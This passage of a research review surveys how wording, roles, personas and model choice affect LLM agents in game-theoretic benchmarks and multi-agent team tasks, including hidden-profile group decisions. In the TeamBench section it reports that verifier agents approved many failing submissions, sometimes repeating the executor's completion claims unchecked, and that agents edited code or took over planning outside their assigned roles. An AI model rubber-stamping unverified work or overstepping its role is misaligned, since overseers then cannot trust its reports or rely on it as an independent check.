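Adding payoffs changes the content of the instructions as well as their wording, because the story gives only a rough idea of how much better one outcome is than another. In the benchmark's Prisoner's Dilemmas, the exact numbers don't change which choice is selfish or which outcome has the highest total payoff, so a player that cares only about itself, or only about the total, has no reason to switch. But a player that weighs its own gain against the other's loss might reasonably respond to the numbers. In Chicken, the numbers can also change which outcomes have the highest total.

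Removing the story had a stronger effect. When given only the payoffs of the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, the models chose the equilibrium action, defection, 91% of the time on average. With the original stories they cooperated in only 47% of cases, so defection was already common. Removing the minister's story also removes the civilians and the risk of accidental war, which a matrix of two players' payoffs leaves out. A model that gives weight to people outside the game has a good reason to act differently when the prompt no longer mentions them.

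Reordering the options is a cleaner test. In the benchmark's coordination games, two players who can't communicate succeed if they choose the same option. Random choices would match half the time, but the models matched 85% of the time when the prompt included payoffs. Shuffling the options reduced this by 10.5 percentage points on average, but by only 3 to 6 for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Many models tended to pick the first option. This is a sensible convention if both players know they see the same list, but it fails without warning if a developer's software shuffles the list for each agent.

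### The same game among executives and among friends

The largest shifts come from an older experiment. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) combined four games with five social settings, such as a business meeting and a chat between friends, and ran each combination 300 times on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2.

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, later estimated the cooperation rates for these two settings from the published charts. They ran no models, so their paper reanalyses the 2024 experiment and doesn't independently confirm it. The table shows their estimates for two of the games. In the Prisoner's Delight, cooperating is best for both the player and the pair.

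| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma, business | Prisoner's Dilemma, friends | Prisoner's Delight, business | Prisoner's Delight, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 32% | 19% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMa-2 | 3% | 91% | 86% | 100% |

Across all four games and three models, the friends' chat raised cooperation by an average of 44 points. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues give a headline figure of 30.7 points because they reduced every shift by 30% to test whether their conclusion would still hold. This reduction is not an estimate of the error in reading the charts, so 30.7 points is not the measured effect.

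With 300 runs in each cell, variation between runs can't explain a jump from 0% to 99%. It is less clear whether this is prompt sensitivity in the strict sense. The friends in the story were trying to reach a compromise, which is arguably an instruction to cooperate, and people also treat friends differently from business rivals. The friends' chat was also unusual among the five settings. Across the whole experiment, Lorè and Heydari found that the choice of game influenced GPT-4 more than the setting did, while the reverse was true of GPT-3.5.

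### Payoff size and language

Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number is a stricter test than changing the story, because standard game theory predicts no effect. Every comparison between payoffs stays the same, so the equilibrium does too. For example, if penalties are multiplied by 10, a penalty of 60 is better than one of 100, just as 6 was better than 10.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this prediction in 10,000 ten-round games of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents had to keep their penalties low. Each player received a penalty of 6 if both chose option A (defection) and 2 if both chose option B (cooperation). If they chose differently, the player who chose A received no penalty and the other received 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten different factors between 0.01 and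 1,000, and each model played against itself.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The highest and lowest of ten rates would differ somewhat by chance. To estimate how much, the researchers shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. For every model, the real gap was larger than nearly all the gaps from shuffled labels.

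Raising the stakes also changed cooperation in different directions across models. Grok mostly defected at the smallest stakes and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as stakes rose. The average gap in cooperation between stake levels across the five models is 15 points, which is smaller than the gap for three of them.

The prediction of no effect assumes the agents care only about the penalties. An agent with a fixed reluctance to betray its partner could reasonably change its behaviour, because the reluctance might outweigh a saving of 0.2 but not one of 200. However, such an agent should defect more as the stakes rise, and Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano defected less. Han and colleagues suggest that models may handle numbers below 1 differently, since most of the change occurred at the low end of the scale, but their experiment can't isolate the cause.

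The agents played the same games in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Within each model, payoff size had about twice as much effect in the most sensitive language as in the least sensitive. English was the most sensitive for four of the five models. But the Chinese and Arabic prompts described the numbers as penalties and then included an instruction to maximise reward, so the comparison between languages mixes a change of language with a change in the stated goal. Comparing payoff sizes within a single language is still fair, because this flaw was present at every payoff size.

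This flaw could matter a great deal, because an agent that reads the numbers as rewards still faces a Prisoner's Dilemma, but with the options swapped. Option B then earns more whatever the other player does, so a selfish agent chooses B, which the experiment counts as cooperation. Such a misreading might explain why, at every scale, Qwen and Grok cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. Han and colleagues don't test this explanation.

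Many of the same researchers had suspected a similar confusion in an earlier study, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy et al., 2025), where Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to be maximising its penalties in Vietnamese and at the smallest payoffs. That study used only three payoff sizes, two languages and older models. GPT-4o became more selfish as payoffs shrank, Mistral Large tended to do the reverse, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern. Models that did well in English often did worse in Vietnamese, and vice versa.

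### When rewording makes little difference

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025), which uses the word game Decrypto. Two teammates, called Alice and Bob, play against an opponent, called Eve. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4. Each turn, Alice receives a code of three different digits and gives one public hint for each digit. Bob and Eve then guess the code separately.

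If the keywords are "airplane", "guitar", "hat" and "plant" and the code is 3-1-2, Alice might say "gentleman", "wing" and "music". Bob can match the hints to the keywords. Eve doesn't know the keywords, but she sees the correct code after every turn, so she gradually learns which hints belong to which number. Alice therefore has to give hints that Bob can decode but Eve can't. The team loses if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses correctly twice, and wins if it lasts eight turns.

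To test the effect of wording, the researchers wrote five versions of the standing instructions and five of the turn-by-turn instructions for both Alice and Bob, giving 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 combinations. For each combination, they ran 32 games with each of three random seeds, or 60,000 games per model, and measured the average number of turns the team survived. The distribution of game lengths hardly changed with the prompts. Model size mattered much more, and Llama 3.1 70B did better than Llama 3.1 8B across the variations.

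This test covers far more wordings than any of the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, but only two models, both from one family released in 2024. Its measure, average game length, is also coarse, because a new prompt could lead Alice to choose completely different hints without changing it. The language models of the time were much better at intercepting hints than at giving them, so Eve won most games. If nearly all teams lose early, there is less room for a better prompt to show an advantage.

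Some newer models also stay stable across wordings when choosing between two actions. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested 12 prompt variants in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. One outcome was worth more to one player. When Gemma 4 and three frontier models could reason before answering, they played much the same way under all 12 variants. Statistical tests found a difference between variants in only 3 of 42 conditions, and chance alone would produce about 2.

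Stable play can still be poor. In the role whose prize the experimenters had raised, Gemma 4 chose the same action in all 40 replies for 65 of 72 prompt versions, so an opponent who noticed the pattern could beat it every time.

Repeated games provide further evidence of stability. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that models did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma and related games but poorly in games that require coordination, and that this pattern held in their robustness checks. GPT-4's behaviour did change when they gave it more information about its opponent, but that changed the facts it had to work with, not just the wording of its instructions.

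Reasoning may make models less sensitive to wording, although the evidence is mixed. Dong and colleagues gave five models seven economic tasks in many equivalent wordings. For each model, they used its choices under some wordings to fit a simple formula that predicts choices from payoffs. They then tested the formula on a new wording and compared its accuracy with that of a formula fitted directly to that wording. The first formula was often less accurate, which means the model's response to the payoffs had changed with the wording. The gap in accuracy was smaller for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Asking the other models to think step by step reduced the gap on average but not in every case.

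### Choices between values and limits of skill

Wording may matter most when a task has more than one defensible answer, which could explain the contrast. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can pursue its own payoff or the joint payoff, and small cues may determine which it takes to be the goal. In Decrypto, the goal is clear, but it is hard to find a hint that Bob will understand and Eve won't. Rewording the rules doesn't help a small model judge what Eve can work out. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly.

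GPT-4's results fit this explanation well. Moving from the business meeting to the friends' chat changed its cooperation rate by 99 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where selfish and cooperative aims conflict, and not at all in the Prisoner's Delight, where they agree. But GPT-3.5's rate changed by about 24 points in both games. The persona experiment also fits the explanation poorly, because the instructions told GPT-5.2 to maximise its own payoff and the layout still changed its behaviour.

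Wording can also change how models rank in a game of skill with a clear goal, such as Kuhn poker. *MEMO* (2026), a study of agents in games, presented the game's rules in five styles, including a gladiator contest, a spy mission and a friendly chat, and the ranking of the models changed from one style to another. This doesn't necessarily mean that any model's play changed much, since a small shift in scores can reorder models that are close together.

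The experiments also differ in their models, their measures and the kinds of rewording they used, and any of these differences could explain the contrast. A direct test would use the same models and apply the same style changes to two versions of a game, one where self-interest and joint welfare conflict and one where they agree. It would also vary the difficulty of each version and rerun every prompt often enough to separate the effect of the wording from ordinary variation between runs.

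## How roles, and the models that fill them, change results

Assigning a role can mean three things. To give the bug-fixing team a verifier, a developer can write "You are the verifier" in an agent's prompt, which only adds a label. The developer can also remove the agent's permission to edit code, which limits what it can do whatever its prompt says. The developer also has to choose which model fills the role. In tests so far, labels alone have rarely helped, limits have affected agents' behavior more than the team's success rate, and the choice of model has sometimes changed accuracy by tens of percentage points.

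### Labels in the prompt

*ExRole* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested role labels on teams of three agents, all running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The agents took turns searching documents or giving an answer, with at most six turns in total. Every question required facts from several documents. In one version, the prompts named a planner, a solver and a verifier and described each job. The table shows the share of 200 questions on each benchmark that each system answered exactly right.

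| System | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 16.5% | 36.5% | 27.0% |
| Three agents, no roles | 20.0% | 38.0% | 33.5% |
| Three agents, hand-written roles | 13.0% | 31.5% | 33.0% |
| Three agents, random role prompts | 16.5% | 36.0% | 34.5% |

The hand-written roles lowered accuracy by about 7 points on two benchmarks and made almost no difference on the third. Each 7-point gap has a standard error of 4 to 5 points if the two sets of answers are independent, so this is weak evidence of harm. But the table contains no evidence that the roles helped. A larger model might make better use of them.

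Liu and colleagues' own method derives roles from records of earlier runs and trains the model to use them. It scored 31.5% on MuSiQue, but training probably explains most of the gain. When they trained four versions equally, the full method scored 30.0%, and a version without the learned roles or the turn-by-turn rewards scored 29.0%. A version that lacked only the roles scored 26.5%. The test used 200 questions, too few to establish that any of these differences is real.

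### Personality prompts

A prompt can also give an agent a personality. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) told every agent in a team that it was very unkind, uncooperative, selfish and cold, which psychologists call low agreeableness. Teams of three wrote small computer games, teams of five developed research ideas, and pairs bargained over the price of a product. In the first two tasks, a language model counted the milestones each team reached. The table shows the results for models from 2024 and 2025, first with ordinary prompts and then with disagreeable ones.

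| Model | Coding milestones | Research milestones | Bargains that ended in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 → 12.4 | 10.5 → 10.8 | 31% → 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.9 → 9.5 | 10.5 → 3.5 | 37% → 1% |
| Grok-3 | 14.4 → 10.9 | 17.0 → 11.8 | 0% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.7 → 8.8 | 9.7 → 5.8 | 18% → 0% |

Keluskar and colleagues argue that coding tasks protect a team from the effects of its agents' rudeness, because a program has to follow the rules of its language however rudely the agents discussed it, while a research idea has no such constraint. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Coding milestones fell in three of the four models. Only Grok-3's drop was statistically clear, but the test used just five tasks and may have missed real drops in the other two. The judged quality of the code didn't fall much, but it averaged only 1.0 to 1.7 out of 5 with ordinary prompts,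 so it had little room to fall.

The collapse in bargaining is less surprising, since a sale requires agreement and the prompt told the agents to be uncooperative. GPT-4o agents still negotiated, moving away from their opening offer in 90% of runs, compared with 95% normally, but they almost never accepted a deal.

The hostile adjectives caused part of the drop. When the prompt instead described the agents as direct, candid and sceptical of consensus, GPT-4o's research score recovered to 8.9, close to its normal 10.5. Grok-3's and DeepSeek's scores barely recovered. Agreement rates in bargaining rose to between 7% and 16%, still well below normal.

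The damage from a single disagreeable agent could also depend on its position in the team. GPT-4o's research teams scored 9.7 with the disagreeable agent in the first position and 4.2 with it in the second. Grok-3's coding teams scored lower with one disagreeable agent in the second position (7.1) than with all agents disagreeable (10.9). Keluskar and colleagues recommend putting a critic first, but DeepSeek's research teams did better with the critic second, so this pilot doesn't establish a general rule.

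### Limits on what each agent can see and do

*TeamBench* enforces roles by restricting what each agent can read and do. Kim and colleagues put the planner, executor and verifier in separate containers, which are isolated environments with their own files and tools. Each container leaves out the files its agent may not read. The verifier can't run commands, so it has to judge the work by reading the code and the executor's test logs.

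To measure what each role contributes, they ran 155 tasks under five conditions, with Gemini-3 Flash as the model throughout.

| Condition | Reads the full requirements | Edits the code | Gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | The agent | The agent | The agent |
| Restricted | Nobody | The agent | Nobody |
| Full team | Planner and verifier | Executor | Verifier |
| No planner | Verifier | Executor | Verifier |
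| No verifier | Planner | Executor | Nobody |

The score for each task was the share of automated checks that the finished work passed. On average, the full team beat the solo agent by 0.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the planner raised the team's score by 2.4 points. Removing the verifier, which checked the team's work, raised the score by 5.5 points.

In one task, a project in three programming languages failed to build because its parts expected different file layouts, and only the requirements specified the correct layout. The restricted agent guessed wrong and scored 0.10. The solo agent read the requirements but spent most of its turns on the wrong part and scored 0.45. In the full team, the planner relayed the correct layout, the verifier rejected two faulty attempts, and the team scored 1.00.

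The verifier was less helpful with a bug in Django. The executor wrote a patch that would have improved the score. The verifier then asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the executor broke one of the original tests while adding it. The full team scored 0.25, compared with 0.33 for the team without a verifier.

Kim and colleagues found that teams helped most on tasks where the solo agent struggled. They sorted the 155 tasks into five equal groups by solo score. The full team scored 15.7 points higher than the solo agent in the lowest group and 8.8 points higher in the next, but 7 to 10 points lower in the other three.

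Some of this pattern would appear even if the team and the solo agent were equally good. A task can fall in the lowest group because the solo run went unusually badly, and the team then tends to look better. The reverse happens in the top group, where solo scores of at least 0.90 also leave the team almost no room to improve. Sorting the tasks by one set of solo runs and comparing the team with a second set would remove the effect of luck.

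How much each role contributed also varied widely between models. Kim and colleagues recorded the share of 90 tasks that each model solved completely. Most of these tasks were also among the 155. These are the results for five of the 13 models.

| Model | Solo | Restricted | No verifier | Full team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 37.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8% | 27.8% | 6.7% | 27.8% |
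| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2% | 31.1% | 1.1% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 35.6% | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 13.3% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 25.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 20 points higher as a team than as a single agent with the full requirements. But a single Sonnet agent without the full requirements did just as well as the team. Something in the solo set-up with full requirements, rather than a lack of teammates, seems to have held Sonnet back, and the same is true of Haiku and GPT-5.4.

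Removing the verifier helped GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3 Flash but reduced Haiku's success rate from 28.9% to 1.1%. Losing a reviewer can hardly explain a drop that large, because Haiku solved 31.1% of the tasks with no teammates. Gemini-3 Flash's 5.5-point gain from removing the verifier was measured on one set of tasks and may not apply to other models.

A role may help a team more when it comes with a tool that the other roles lack. In five tasks, Kim and colleagues gave the planner a program for analysing code, such as a scanner for security flaws. Teams of Gemini models averaged 60.6% with this analysis and 44.9% without it.

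### Information lost between planner and executor

Separating the roles makes the team depend on messages. For 15 tasks, Kim and colleagues listed which terms in the requirements a correct solution depends on, then looked for them in 792 runs. The planner's messages contained 79% of these terms on average, while the executor's commands and their output contained only 24%. On average, 21% of the terms the planner passed on reappeared in the executor's work.

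This measure exaggerates the loss, because an agent can follow an instruction without repeating its words. If the planner tells the executor not to change the order format, the executor can comply by leaving that code alone, but the measure will count the instruction as lost. Still, the planner's high figure suggests that most of the loss happened after the planner sent its message, unlike in the earlier shop example, where the planner left out a sentence.

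People working under the same limits reported a similar problem. In 32 surveys from human teams, 14 responses listed information missing across roles as a main cause of difficulty. Only time pressure came up more often, in 17 responses.

### Verifiers that approve failing work

Kim and colleagues also did 2,025 team runs with different models in the three roles, and compared the verifiers' verdicts with the automated checks. The verifier gave a verdict in 1,083 of those runs.

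| | Work passed the checks | Work failed the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier approved | 285 | 384 |
| Verifier rejected | 20 | 394 |

Verifiers approved 384 of 778 failing submissions, or 49.4%. They rejected only 20 of 305 good ones, or 6.6%. In the other 942 runs the verdict was missing because of software errors, timeouts or verifiers that never took their turn. Counting all of these as failing work that the verifier rejected lowers the rate of wrong approvals to 384/(778 + 942), or 22.3%. This figure is generous because it counts verifiers as catching failures in runs where they gave no verdict.

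Rejections were much more informative than approvals. Among the runs with a verdict, 28% of submissions were good, compared with 43% of approved submissions and 5% of rejected ones. A team that retries after every rejection would therefore rarely redo good work, but more than half of the work it finally accepts could still be faulty.

The rate of wrong approvals was 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77% for Gemini-3 Flash, although Gemini gave a verdict in only 199 of its 675 runs. Haiku often approved work without looking at the executor's evidence. Gemini tended to repeat the executor's claim that the job was complete.

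Some of the automated checks may be wrong. Kim and colleagues audited 90 tasks and found solutions that passed the checks for only 58. On the tasks that passed the full audit, verifiers still approved 38.7% of failing work. The ban on running tests probably also made verification harder. Human verifiers in the same position were lenient too, approving all 11 of their teams' submissions, which met 60% of the checks on average.

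### Prompted and enforced roles

A developer can tell a verifier in its prompt not to edit code, or enforce that rule with permissions. Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches on 25 tasks with models from three companies. Teams passed 42.7% of 150 runs when roles were set only by prompts and 40.5% of 148 runs when roles were enforced. If the runs are independent, the difference has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so either approach could be better by several points.

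The agents' behavior differed much more. Verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times with prompted roles and 72 times with enforced ones. But executors took over planning more often with enforced roles (416 times) than with prompted ones (261 times). The overall share of turns that broke a role's rules was almost the same, at 6.4% and 6.2%.

These teams have similar pass rates, but they aren't equivalent for a company that relies on the verifier as an independent check. A verifier that has rewritten the code is then approving its own work.

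### Choosing a model for each role

The same two models can succeed or fail depending on which one plans. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, tested all 16 pairings of four models as planner and executor on five benchmarks. The planner wrote a numbered list of steps, naming the tool for each, and the executor carried them out. The table shows what happened when two models swapped roles.

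| Benchmark | Model A and model B | A plans, B executes | B plans, A executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite (software bugs) | GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M2.7 | 76.2% | 48.1% |
| SWE-bench Lite | GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.8% | 32.0% |
| MCP-Atlas (general tool use) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 68.8% | 35.4% |
| FinanceBench (financial documents) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 47.3% |

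Jiang and colleagues report margins of error of 2 to 3 points for each score, which seem too narrow. On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a success rate of 70% has a 95% margin of about 5 points. The effects of the three large swaps in the table would still be clear with a margin of that size, but many smaller differences in the study would not.

Their headline figure for the benefit of mixing models, 44 points, depends on a weak baseline. It compares the team of GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M2.7 with a cost-matched blend of two single-model teams, one using GPT-5.4 and the other MiniMax-M2.7. The MiniMax-only team solved just 20.2% of the bugs. The mixed team's advantage over the best single-model team available at the same cost is 8 points. On three other benchmarks, the largest advantages measured this way were 2 to 9 points.

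To find out which role limits a team, Jiang and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-4B with the larger Qwen3.5-27B in each role, separately and together.

| Planner and executor | MedAgentBench (clinical records) | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Small, small | 60.0% | 28.7% |
| Large, small | 88.0% | 20.0% |
| Small, large | 62.0% | 60.0% |
| Large, large | 92.0% | 57.3% |

The value of a better planner is the average of its effect with a small executor and its effect with a large one. This average is called a Shapley value. On MedAgentBench it is

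½(88.0 − 60.0) + ½(92.0 − 62.0) = 29 points,

while the same calculation gives 3 points for a better executor. On FinanceBench, a better executor is worth 34.3 points and a better planner −5.7. Clinical tasks mostly require choosing the right request to the records system, which the planner can do in advance. Financial questions require the executor to work through long documents. With stronger models the differences shrink, and a better executor was worth only 6 points on FinanceBench when MiniMax-M2.7 gave way to GLM-5.1.

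The executor also typically cost about six times as much per task as the planner, because it rereads the growing record of tool results at every step. In one set of FinanceBench runs, the planner wrote 634 tokens per task and the executor read 239,071. Using a cheaper executor can therefore save most of the money. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.6 in both roles scored 80.2% at $1.28 per task. With Qwen3.5-27B as the executor, the team scored 80.6% at $0.11. But Qwen3.5-27B was unreliable as the executor on MCP-Atlas, where it scored 62% to 70% with three of the planners and 28% with GLM-5.1.

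The choice of model also affected whether a verifier was useful. The verifier reviewed the plan before the executor started and approved it unless it found a concrete defect. On MCP-Atlas, with MiniMax-M2.7 as the executor, accuracy rose from 69.9% to 83.8% when GPT-5.4 checked GLM-5.1's plans. When GLM-5.1 checked GPT-5.4's plans, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 75.3%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a verifier is worth adding only if it would have been a better planner than the model that wrote the plan. The results fit this rule, but they cover only a few combinations of models.

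How well a model performs alone is a poor guide to how well it will do in a role. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which one agent argues for an answer, another argues against it and a third judges. On questions about photographs, the model Pixtral answered 70.3% correctly alone and 62.2% when it filled all three roles. Claude 3.5 scored about 63.5% either way. On graduate-level science questions, the two models did almost equally well alone, but debates among Claude agents were 10 points more accurate than debates among Pixtral agents.

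Zhang and colleagues therefore chose which model would fill each role question by question. Every candidate wrote a trial contribution for each role, all the candidates scored the results, and the model with the highest-scoring contribution took the role. This method reached 59.2% accuracy on the science questions, compared with 54.2% for the best single-model debate. Better role assignment may not explain the whole gain. Correct answers score higher, so the procedure also compares several attempts at the question before the debate begins, which could raise accuracy even if roles didn't matter.

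### How stable the best assignment is

Kim and colleagues tested all 27 ways of assigning Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini to the three *TeamBench* roles. Each team attempted 25 tasks with three seeds, for 75 runs. The best team, with Gemini as the planner and Haiku in the other two roles, passed 26.7% of its runs and cost $20.52 in total. A team of three Haiku agents passed 22.7% and cost $39.58.

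In numbers of runs, that is 20 successes against 17. If all the runs are independent, the difference has a standard error of

√(0.267 × 0.733/75 + 0.227 × 0.773/75) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percentage points, so a gap of 4 points doesn't establish that the mixed team is better. The difference in cost is much more convincing.

The ranking of the 27 teams changed greatly from one seed to another. The rank correlation between seeds was only 0.09 to 0.28, where 1 means identical orderings and around 0 means unrelated ones. For 28.9% of team-task pairs, the outcome flipped between seeds. The models ran at temperature zero, but each seed generated different task files, with new settings, field names or bug locations, so the instability combines rerun variation with variation between tasks.

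The flip rate allows a more precise estimate of the error, because both teams faced the same 25 tasks. If a team passes a task with probability p, the chance that three independent runs don't all agree is 3p(1 − p). This averages 0.289, the flip rate, so p(1 − p) averages about 0.096. The standard error of the gap between two teams is then √(2 × 0.096/75), or about 5 points, still larger than the 4-point gap.

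Picking the best of 27 teams also favors lucky ones. If every team had the same true pass rate, equal to the average of about 17.5%, the same calculation gives an expected top score of about 25% from luck alone.

Kim and colleagues got steadier results by averaging each model's scores in a role over all nine teams in which it filled that role. Haiku scored about 3 points higher than the others as the executor, and GPT-5.4 Mini had the highest average as the verifier. The planners' averages were too close to separate. Even Haiku's 3-point advantage is only about one and a half standard errors if the runs are independent.

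Accuracy also varied when Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned a model to each debate role. They made three assignments and tested each on 448 science questions. In one style of debate, accuracy ranged from 53.6% to 60.3%. They didn't report repeated runs of each assignment, so some of this spread could be variation between runs, even though they set the temperature to zero.

Jiang and colleagues found their best teams easier to identify. They picked the most accurate team on half of each benchmark's tasks and checked it on the other half, repeating this for five random splits. On four of the five benchmarks, the team they picked most often was also the best on the full benchmark, and on the fifth it came second. The larger gaps between their teams probably explain much of the contrast with *TeamBench*. But agreement was also more likely because the full benchmark includes the tasks used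 to pick the team. The test divides tasks rather than runs, so it doesn't show whether the same team would win if every team ran again.

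## What happens when each agent holds only part of the information

In *TeamBench*, the planner began with all the requirements and had to pass them on. Many teams face a harder situation, called partial information, where each agent sees only some of the facts the task depends on. Often no agent knows which of its facts the others lack. Groups of agents then tend to choose wrongly, even when each member could have solved the task alone if given all the facts.

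### The evacuation task

Psychologists study this problem with the hidden-profile task, a group decision in which the shared facts favour a wrong option and the facts that only one member holds reveal the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) gives an example in which four community leaders must decide where to evacuate a village. West City is across a bridge, East Town is beyond a tunnel, and villagers can reach North Hill by a driveway or on foot.

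| Who knows it | Facts |
|---|---|
| All four agents | The three routes; West City's hotels are ready with supplies; East Town offers shelter and volunteers; North Hill's school is usable but lacks privacy; a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill |
| Agent 1 only | The river is just below the bridge |
| Agent 2 only | A dam upstream will release water in a minute |
| Agent 3 only | The supply truck was heading to the tunnel |
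| Agent 4 only | A massive fire blocks the supply truck |

Based on the shared facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice because it has poor shelter and a mudslide on the way. The private facts reverse this, but only when they are combined in pairs. The bridge is still usable when the river is high, and water from the dam might do no harm if the river were low, but together these two facts mean that the bridge is about to flood. Similarly, agent 3 knows where the truck was going but not that it is in trouble, while agent 4 knows about the fire but not where it is. Together, they can work out that the fire has probably closed the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which villagers can still reach by car.

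No agent can solve this by reasoning from its own facts alone. Each has to mention a fact that may seem unimportant, and nobody has told the agents that their facts differ.

People find such tasks difficult too. According to *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), it is well documented that human groups talk more about facts everyone has than about facts only one member holds. Li and colleagues tested groups of four people on three tasks of this kind. Before talking, 12.5% of participants chose correctly, and 38.5% did after a 15-minute chat. Among participants who had all the facts from the start, 60.4% chose correctly. For GPT-4.1 agents, the three figures were 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3%, so the agents gained less from discussion than people did but were better at using a complete set of facts.

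### HiddenBench

Li and colleagues then built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks. They wrote three themselves, adapted five from psychology experiments and selected the other 57 from 200 that GPT-4.1 generated. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own.

Across 15 models, mostly from 2025, an average of 30.1% of agents chose the right option after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The groups did no better than random guessing among three options, and most of the tasks offer at least three.

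The selection process guarantees some of this pattern, because the tasks had to be hard for GPT-4.1 agents with partial information and easy for those with all the facts. But Li and colleagues didn't select tasks based on what happened after discussion, so the process didn't guarantee that the groups would fail to recover.

Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, scoring 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% with all the facts. Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 55.0% after discussion and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite 39.4%. Discussion did not improve GPT-5-Nano's score. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower in a group than alone with all the facts, the largest gap of any model. A model's score with all the facts was therefore a poor predictor of its groups' scores. In the transcripts, agents using the best models noticed when another agent's fact was new to them and asked for more, while agents using weaker models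 quickly agreed on a popular option such as East Town.

### Prompts, rounds, group size and dissent

Li and colleagues tested whether a simple change to the set-up would help, mostly using GPT-4.1 on the three tasks they had written. They got these results when they changed the instructions.

| Instruction to the agents | Share of agents choosing correctly |
|---|---|
| Be cooperative | 20.0% |
| Be very cooperative | 24.2% |
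| Think step by step | 22.2% |
| Other people may have different information | 36.7% |
| Share all your information | 46.7% |
| (All the facts from the start, no discussion) | 73.3% |

Tone made little difference as long as the agents were friendly, but telling them to be conflictual reduced accuracy to 1.7%. The two instructions that helped most both concerned information. One gave the agents a new fact about their situation and the other gave them a new task, so both changed more than the wording. Even the instruction to share everything closed only about half the gap.

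Longer discussions didn't solve the problem either. Accuracy was 10.8% after 5 rounds, 20.0% after 10, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. Li and colleagues suggest that long discussions entrench a wrong consensus. But if the margins they report are standard errors, the drop from 15 to 20 rounds is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

Discussion generally helped larger groups less. It raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three, 25.0 in groups of four, 6.4 in groups of five, 19.7 in groups of six and 0.6 in groups of seven. Each size had its own tasks, with only five tasks for each of the three largest sizes, which may explain the uneven pattern. Every additional agent also held another fact that the group needed, so the test can't separate the effect of having more agents from the effect of scattering the facts more widely.

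Adding a dissenter, an agent told to take an opposing stance, had opposite effects on different models. In groups of four, one dissenter raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% and lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. GPT-5-Mini's accuracy rose from zero to 36.1% with two or three dissenters, and GPT-4.1-Mini reached its highest accuracy, 58.3%, when all four agents were dissenters. Li and colleagues argue that opposition helps groups that would otherwise agree too soon but disrupts those already sharing their facts well.

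These samples are small. The scores for every model except GPT-4.1 are multiples of 1/36, which fits nine discussions with four votes each. Gemini-2.5-Flash's drop is still clear, at about three standard errors even if all four agents in a discussion always vote together. On the same assumption, GPT-4.1's gain is about two standard errors.

### Forced disclosure and other remedies

A group can fail because no agent mentions the crucial facts, or because the agents share them but draw the wrong conclusion. To distinguish these causes, Li and colleagues tested three interventions on 18 tasks. With forced disclosure, the software added all of an agent's information to its first message, so sharing no longer depended on the agent's judgement. In the secretary condition, an extra agent summarised the discussion after each round.

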